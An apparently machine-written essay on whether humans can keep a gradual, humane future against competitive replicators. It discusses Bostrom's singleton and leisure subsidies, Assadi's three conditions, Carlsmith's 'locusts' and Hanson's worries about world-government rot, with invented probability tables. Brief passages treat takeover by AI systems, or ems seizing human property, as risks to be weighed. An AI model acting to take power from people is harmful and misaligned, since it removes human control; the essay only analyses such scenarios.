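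Some transhumanists want posthumans to live alongside ordinary humans, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres finds it implausible, because posthumans would have no use for people who took up resources. Caplan gave a calculation that supports this fear. Ems run so fast that many of their generations would pass in one human year. If there were 100 of them, and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing the property of biological humans, then

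chance of a seizure within a year = 1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%.

The calculation assumes that every generation is equally likely to try. In practice, a law that had lasted 50 generations might be safer than a new one. Posthumans might also support humans out of affection, as people support elderly parents who no longer earn anything. Torres is right that modified humans could end our species as surely as machines could, but the losses would be different.

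| Possible reason for regret | Modified humans | Uploads | Machines with no human ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do not descend from us | Does not apply | Applies to everyone whom nobody copied | Applies |
| They are not human organisms | Applies only after extreme changes | Applies | Applies |
| They may not be conscious | Hardly applies | Applies if consciousness needs a living brain | Applies most strongly |
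| They do not share our ways of life | Applies after large changes | Applies after heavy editing | Depends on how people make them |
| Nobody now alive cares about them | Rarely applies at first | Rarely applies at first | Usually applies |

Force would be wrong in every column, and Fukuyama's fear for equality applies wherever ordinary humans live beside much stronger beings, whatever their origin. The differences between the columns also shrink with time. Suppose that after 10,000 years of editing, the descendants of an upload do nothing but calculate, while a machine that people built from scratch has grown up among families, tells jokes and visits its old teacher in hospital. Someone who had to choose which of them would inherit the world would probably choose the machine. If so, descent matters to us mainly because it usually comes with the other two ties.

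## Could human limits be kept, and at what cost?

A gradual future within human limits will last only if something protects it from tougher competitors. People who keep one mind each, rarely copy themselves and spend time with their friends would otherwise lose out to rivals who do none of this, as would machines that tell jokes and visit their old teachers.

Bostrom argues that being fitter would not give the replicators a better claim to the world. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but their victory would not be a good thing. So less fit beings may still deserve protection. Protecting them may also be possible, even though nobody can stop natural selection, because which types are fit depends partly on laws and institutions that people can change. For example, an upload gains nothing from wanting a thousand copies of itself if the law denies those copies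 computers to run on.

### Prevention, taxes and subsidies

Bostrom sees only two ways to protect eudaemonic agents, who stay conscious and do worthwhile things for their own sake. One is to stop dangerous types from arising. Engineers could prevent copying errors, but nobody could foresee every change that comes from learning, enhancement or exchanging modules. A society that wanted safety would have to ban experiments and enhancement, and Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself. It would also have to remove the people who already prefer extra copies of themselves to leisure, and he sees no practical and ethical way to do that. He would therefore use prevention only in clear cases, such as a law against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

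The other way is to change what society rewards. A government could ban uploads from renting mental abilities they used to have themselves, but that would be expensive, because much work is cheapest when outsourced. Bostrom prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their own abilities. Outsourcing would then continue where it saved the most. The government could raise the tax until eudaemonic agents were no longer outcompeted.

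A small tax might be enough to stop uploads without leisure from outgrowing those with it. Suppose that uploads with leisure earn 95 a day and uploads without it earn 100, the two groups are the same size, and everyone spends all their income on copies. A daily tax of 2.5 on each upload without leisure pays for a subsidy of 2.5 to each upload with it. Both then have 97.5, so the two groups grow at the same rate. If only 1 per cent of uploads had leisure, a tax of 0.05 would be enough, because 99 taxpayers would support each recipient. But if leisure halved a worker's earnings, groups of equal size would need a tax of 25.

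Bostrom doesn't want to tax every other kind of agent out of existence. He cares about the amount that eudaemonic agents have, even if it is a small share of the whole, and he sees other agents as dangerous if they would reduce that amount. People benefit from many species that pose no threat to them, and they could benefit in the same way from unconscious robots that own property and add to total wealth.

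### Why markets and single countries might fail

Bostrom gives three reasons to subsidise leisure, even though people who value it can already pay for it themselves. Stronger rivals might seize their property, or might reach unclaimed parts of space first. People with leisure might also lose their taste for it, or have children who don't share it, and the group would then shrink even if its property were safe. Bostrom suggests a "safety pact" as a partial remedy. Before modifying its own mind, an upload would give a trusted copy the power to reverse any change that the original would not have approved.

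The third reason is that the survival of such agents may be a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Suppose a million people would each be willing to pay $100 to ensure that someone still enjoys music in the distant future, and that this costs $10 million. They could fund it for $10 each, but each would get the same benefit if only the others paid, so too few may contribute.

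A national government could solve that problem among its own citizens by collecting the $10 as a tax. But it would then hold back its own economy while other countries let theirs grow faster. If one country grows by 3 per cent a year because it protects leisure, and an equally rich neighbour grows by 4 per cent because it doesn't, the neighbour is 2.6 times as rich after a century. Bostrom concludes that selection would reappear among countries. The protective country would be pushed aside or give up its policy.

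For this reason Bostrom thinks that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. It would have no outside competitors to punish it for producing less than it could. He considers whether eudaemonic agents could instead survive by joining the winning side in a war over resources, since advanced minds might be able to bind themselves permanently to an alliance. But an alliance that had beaten all its rivals and could enforce its laws would itself be a singleton, and people could have created one without the war.

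In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says that a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major matters such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could do this. Even a moral code might, if its followers everywhere favoured one another and everyone else stood to gain by joining. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies were within reach. Bostrom therefore suggests that a singleton could delay settling space until it knew how to build colonists who wanted to obey its basic laws and would pass that wish on.

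The case for a singleton assumes that protecting leisure makes a country weaker and that stronger countries can exploit that weakness. The second assumption may not hold, because a rich neighbour does not threaten a country it cannot invade or buy.

### Assadi's three conditions

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the researcher Guive Assadi allows for more ways to avoid this outcome. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from an area of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were worse nourished than hunter-gatherers and had more diseases.

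In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Assadi describes farming as a change humanity did not choose, though he admits that no one who lived through it left an account of not wanting to farm. His view is plausible without such evidence, since no one then could have chosen for humanity as a whole. But an unchosen change can still turn out well, as farming eventually led to cities, medicine and Bach, and Assadi leaves open how good an evolutionary future would be. He asks what people would have chosen beforehand, because those who live in a future will probably approve of it anyway.

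Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. The most obvious is a world government, which could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Countries might form one by agreement, or one country might conquer the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and Assadi notes that a similar jump could raise a country's share from 15 per cent to 95. A world government would also have to last, because one that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth can no longer support life.

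The second condition is strong coordination without a world government. In the 1970s, fishers at Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by limiting the number of licences and dividing the water into numbered places. They drew lots for the places, moved along by one each day, and monitored and enforced the scheme themselves. Monitoring and enforcement are harder for rival powers, who cannot watch each other as easily and have reason to hide what they are doing.

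Technology might help enforce limits. Assadi discusses reliable lie detectors and "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce an agreement. But he also describes a 2015 programming contest whose entrants had to write software for inspecting nuclear weapons that looked innocent but secretly cheated. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling fakes. Two powers that built a treaty bot together would each have to worry that the other had hidden a similar cheat in it.

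The third condition is a strong advantage for defence. Some Andaman Islanders could keep hunting and gathering long after farmers had taken over the continents, because for most of that time farmers had no ships that could reach them. If defence between galaxies is as strong as some writers expect, groups in separate galaxies might be just as safe. But they would first have to survive the period before settlement, when everyone still lives within reach of everyone else.

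Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government)
× P(no strong coordination, given no world government)
× P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these).

With invented odds of one half at each step, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent.

The bound holds only if an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent. Assadi finds it hard to see what else could prevent one, but his own argument suggests that rapid technological change might. He thinks competition has had less influence on recent history because technology changes too quickly for selection to sort institutions before conditions change again. If change stayed that fast, selection might never catch up. Assadi expects technology to slow down eventually, since there is probably a best way to do most things, though this isn't certain. If the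 absence of all three conditions led to an evolutionary future only 60 per cent of the time, the same odds would give 7.5 per cent.

The figure also leaves out extinction and a takeover by AI systems. If there were a 20 per cent chance that one of these came first, the figure would fall from 12.5 to 10 per cent. But it would rise if it included the possibility of a world government that does nothing to restrain competition.

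Assadi concludes that dismissing an evolutionary future requires being very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold. Moderate confidence in each can be enough. Someone who gave each condition a four-in-five chance of holding, even if the others failed, would be 99.2 per cent confident that at least one would hold, which gives a bound of only 0.8 per cent. But few people have good grounds for even that much confidence about politics and warfare in the distant future.

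### Suppressing rivals before they grow

Agents with locust-like values want growth and consumption for their own sake. Carlsmith acknowledges that if such agents would win an open competition, somebody has to prevent people from creating them or stop them while they are still weak. That could mean limits on reproduction, space settlement, weapons or technical progress. Carlsmith compares such control to the myth of Cronus, who heard a prophecy that his children would overthrow him and ate them as they were born.

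The comparison is apt because the victims would not yet have done anything wrong. A government that waited for proof might be too late, while one that acted early would need to predict which minds would become dangerous and decide where to draw the line. Carlsmith thinks agents may gradually come to value power for its own sake, so there may be no moment when an ordinary ambitious person turns into a locust. He still believes that the best futures would require a lot of this kind of prevention.

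One of Carlsmith's listeners pointed out that even a civilisation that had completely restrained its own competitiveness could later lose to aliens who had not. Carlsmith thought it more likely that life is too rare for any aliens to be within reach. Hanson does expect us to meet expanding aliens, and gives this as one reason stopping evolution would work only for a time.

### Tyranny without an end

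Caplan worries that a world government would help a tyranny last. In highlights from a book chapter posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that Hitler's regime survived for less than 13 years, and that the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. To last, a regime must therefore find new leaders as committed as the old ones. Free countries make this difficult, because a regime that lets its future leaders learn from the outside world may lose their loyalty, and one that does not will fall behind.

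A world state would have no outside world to learn from or fall behind. In a passage of *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that Assadi quotes, Caplan argues that such a state could stagnate and still survive. Its rulers could follow the rule "Avoid all change", which is easier to apply than a rule against only the changes that threaten the regime. On Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He described this as a guess.

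Caplan thinks the greatest technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession, but Assadi lists some of the same technologies among the things that could let humanity choose its future. Leaders who never aged could keep their values in power indefinitely, and so could AI systems that preserved the same goals for ever. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect the gradual future, because these technologies would be just as useful to a tyrant as to someone who wanted to preserve friendship and music.

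Some of Caplan's readers argued about whether good planning could remove the danger. One proposed a democratic world constitution and thought a would-be despot would struggle to seize emergency powers without a foreign enemy to blame. Another replied that governments already ignore constitutions, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. The first reader is right that despots use foreign enemies as an excuse, but they can also invent enemies at home. A singleton that hunted for hidden locusts would always have such an enemy to blame.

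Bostrom accepts much of this. When one country goes bad, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to better places. None of this would help in a bad singleton, where "All the eggs are in one basket". He still thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. If he is right, people may have more influence over what kind of singleton forms than over whether one forms.

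### Stasis and rot

A world government might also decay without anyone abusing it. Hanson's short paper *Will World Government Rot?* (2021) collects examples of systems that decay. Programmers keep adding features to large software systems until every part depends on every other and changes become too expensive, so the whole system is replaced. Legal codes also grow tangled, though the Roman emperor Justinian showed that a ruler can simplify one. Older companies grow more slowly, industries with very few companies innovate less, and empires fall. In a note added in 2023, Hanson cites a study which found that premodern states also tended to decay with age.

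Other systems seem to improve for as long as they last. Individual animals age and die, but life as a whole has kept producing new forms and spreading to new places. The difference seems to be that newcomers replace the parts of these systems that fail. Hanson asks whether a world government would improve or decay, and does not claim to know. The examples suggest it would be vulnerable because no other world government could take over from it, the way competitors take a decaying company's customers.

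In 2026 Hanson extended this into a general defence of competition. He argued that the main driver of cultural evolution was war in the farming era and has been capitalism in the industrial era, although people regard both as close to evil, and that moral norms mostly restrained competition. He thinks that where competition has weakened, values drift in directions that do not help a culture survive. He therefore thinks it would be a mistake to build a world government to defend our shared values, because they are already changing fast. He advises people who want to keep something unusual, such as open inquiry, to combine it with habits that compete well, which he thinks now means letting capitalism run most things.

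This argument is good against a plan to freeze present values, which would also preserve our mistakes, but it is a weaker defence of leaving competition alone. Hanson shows at most that competition makes cultures better at lasting, and a culture can last because it is cruel. Open inquiry would also be safe in his package only while it helped the package compete. Competition also does harm that Hanson himself wants to avoid. In October 2026 he wrote, in a post listed on his blog, that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to drive adaptation besides "mass death and fragmentation".

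Managed evolution would be one such way. In *A Governance Innovation Crisis*, Hanson says that a culture could use reason to steer itself towards goals that help it survive, but that this takes competent government, which no proven method yet provides. He proposes futarchy, in which people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. But better government, though it reduces the danger of rot, makes a badly chosen goal more dangerous. *Beware Competent World Govt* describes a world futarchy given the goals of preserving itself for as long as possible and keeping its residents pleased, which might skilfully prevent any rival from arising while humanity shrank comfortably towards extinction.

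### Could control be limited?

Defenders of a singleton can reply that most of these fears concern an overbearing one. Bostrom imagines a machine that people would hardly notice in daily life, because it would enforce only a few background conditions, such as security. It need not resemble a large bureaucracy, and it could deliberately maintain many different societies so that people in a failing one could learn from the others. A reader of Hanson's paper on rot similarly proposed a central body that would deal with threats to the whole planet, guarantee human rights and leave nearly everything else alone.

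This would help with stagnation. If a hundred societies try different laws, the rest can learn from the one that does best, and nobody has to go to war. It helps less with tyranny, because even the most modest singleton must be able to defeat every challenger. Citizens would have to trust it to keep using that power sparingly, and no one outside could stop it if it didn't. If the singleton were a machine, they would also have to trust that its makers had given it the right goals at the start.

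A narrower ban might require less power. One of Carlsmith's listeners suggested letting people hold any values except locust-like ones. That would allow music lovers, hermits and even paper clip collectors, who all want to use resources for something and so have reason to make agreements. Carlsmith agreed that the problem shrinks if only a few kinds of values are dangerous, but said one would first have to rule out the other handicaps that good agents might have.

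Even a narrow ban on building locusts can need wide enforcement. To be sure that nobody was building one, inspectors might have to look inside every laboratory, and perhaps every mind. How much surveillance the ban needed would depend on how quickly a hidden locust could become too strong to stop. If defence is strong, governments could wait until one appeared and then contain it, which would be far less intrusive.

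Several powers could also enforce such a ban by treaty. Assadi suggests in a note that coordination among states may be a more promising goal than world government. States that kept their independence could still take in each other's refugees and show each other better ways to live. But they could also cheat, and the treaty might fail when one of them saw a chance to win.

### Comparing likely versions

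An ideal singleton would protect leisure, friendship and art for ever and interfere with nothing else. That is a reason to try to build one only if the result is likely to be close to the ideal. The attempt might instead produce a permanent tyranny, which could be worse than a world of replicators, especially if the replicators felt nothing.

Suppose a lasting gradual future is worth 100, a permanent tyranny −100, and a replicator world 0, the same as an empty universe. "Broad control" means a singleton that manages reproduction, technology and settlement. "Narrow ban" means an agreement that forbids only locust-like agents. The probabilities in the table are invented. They include some risk of tyranny even without control, because open competition could end with one power conquering the rest.

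| Policy | Gradual future lasts | Replicators take over | Permanent tyranny | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 30% | 65% | 5% | 25 |
| Narrow ban | 50% | 40% | 10% | 40 |
| Broad control | 60% | 10% | 30% | 30 |

For broad control, the sum is 0.6 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × (−100) = 30. Broad control doubles the chance of the gradual future compared with no control, but it also makes tyranny six times as likely, which cancels most of the gain. The narrow ban has the highest value, although it leaves a 40 per cent chance of replicators. If reformers could reduce the chance of tyranny under broad control to 20 per cent and raise the chance of the gradual future to 70 per cent, its value would rise to 50 and it would rank first.

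The ranking of the policies also depends on how bad each failure is. If the replicators suffer and their world is worth −50, no control falls to −7.5, the narrow ban to 20 and broad control only to 25, making broad control the best choice. If the replicators feel nothing and a permanent tyranny is worth −300, no control is worth 15, the narrow ban 20 and broad control −30. Broad control is then the worst choice, even though it still makes the gradual future most likely.
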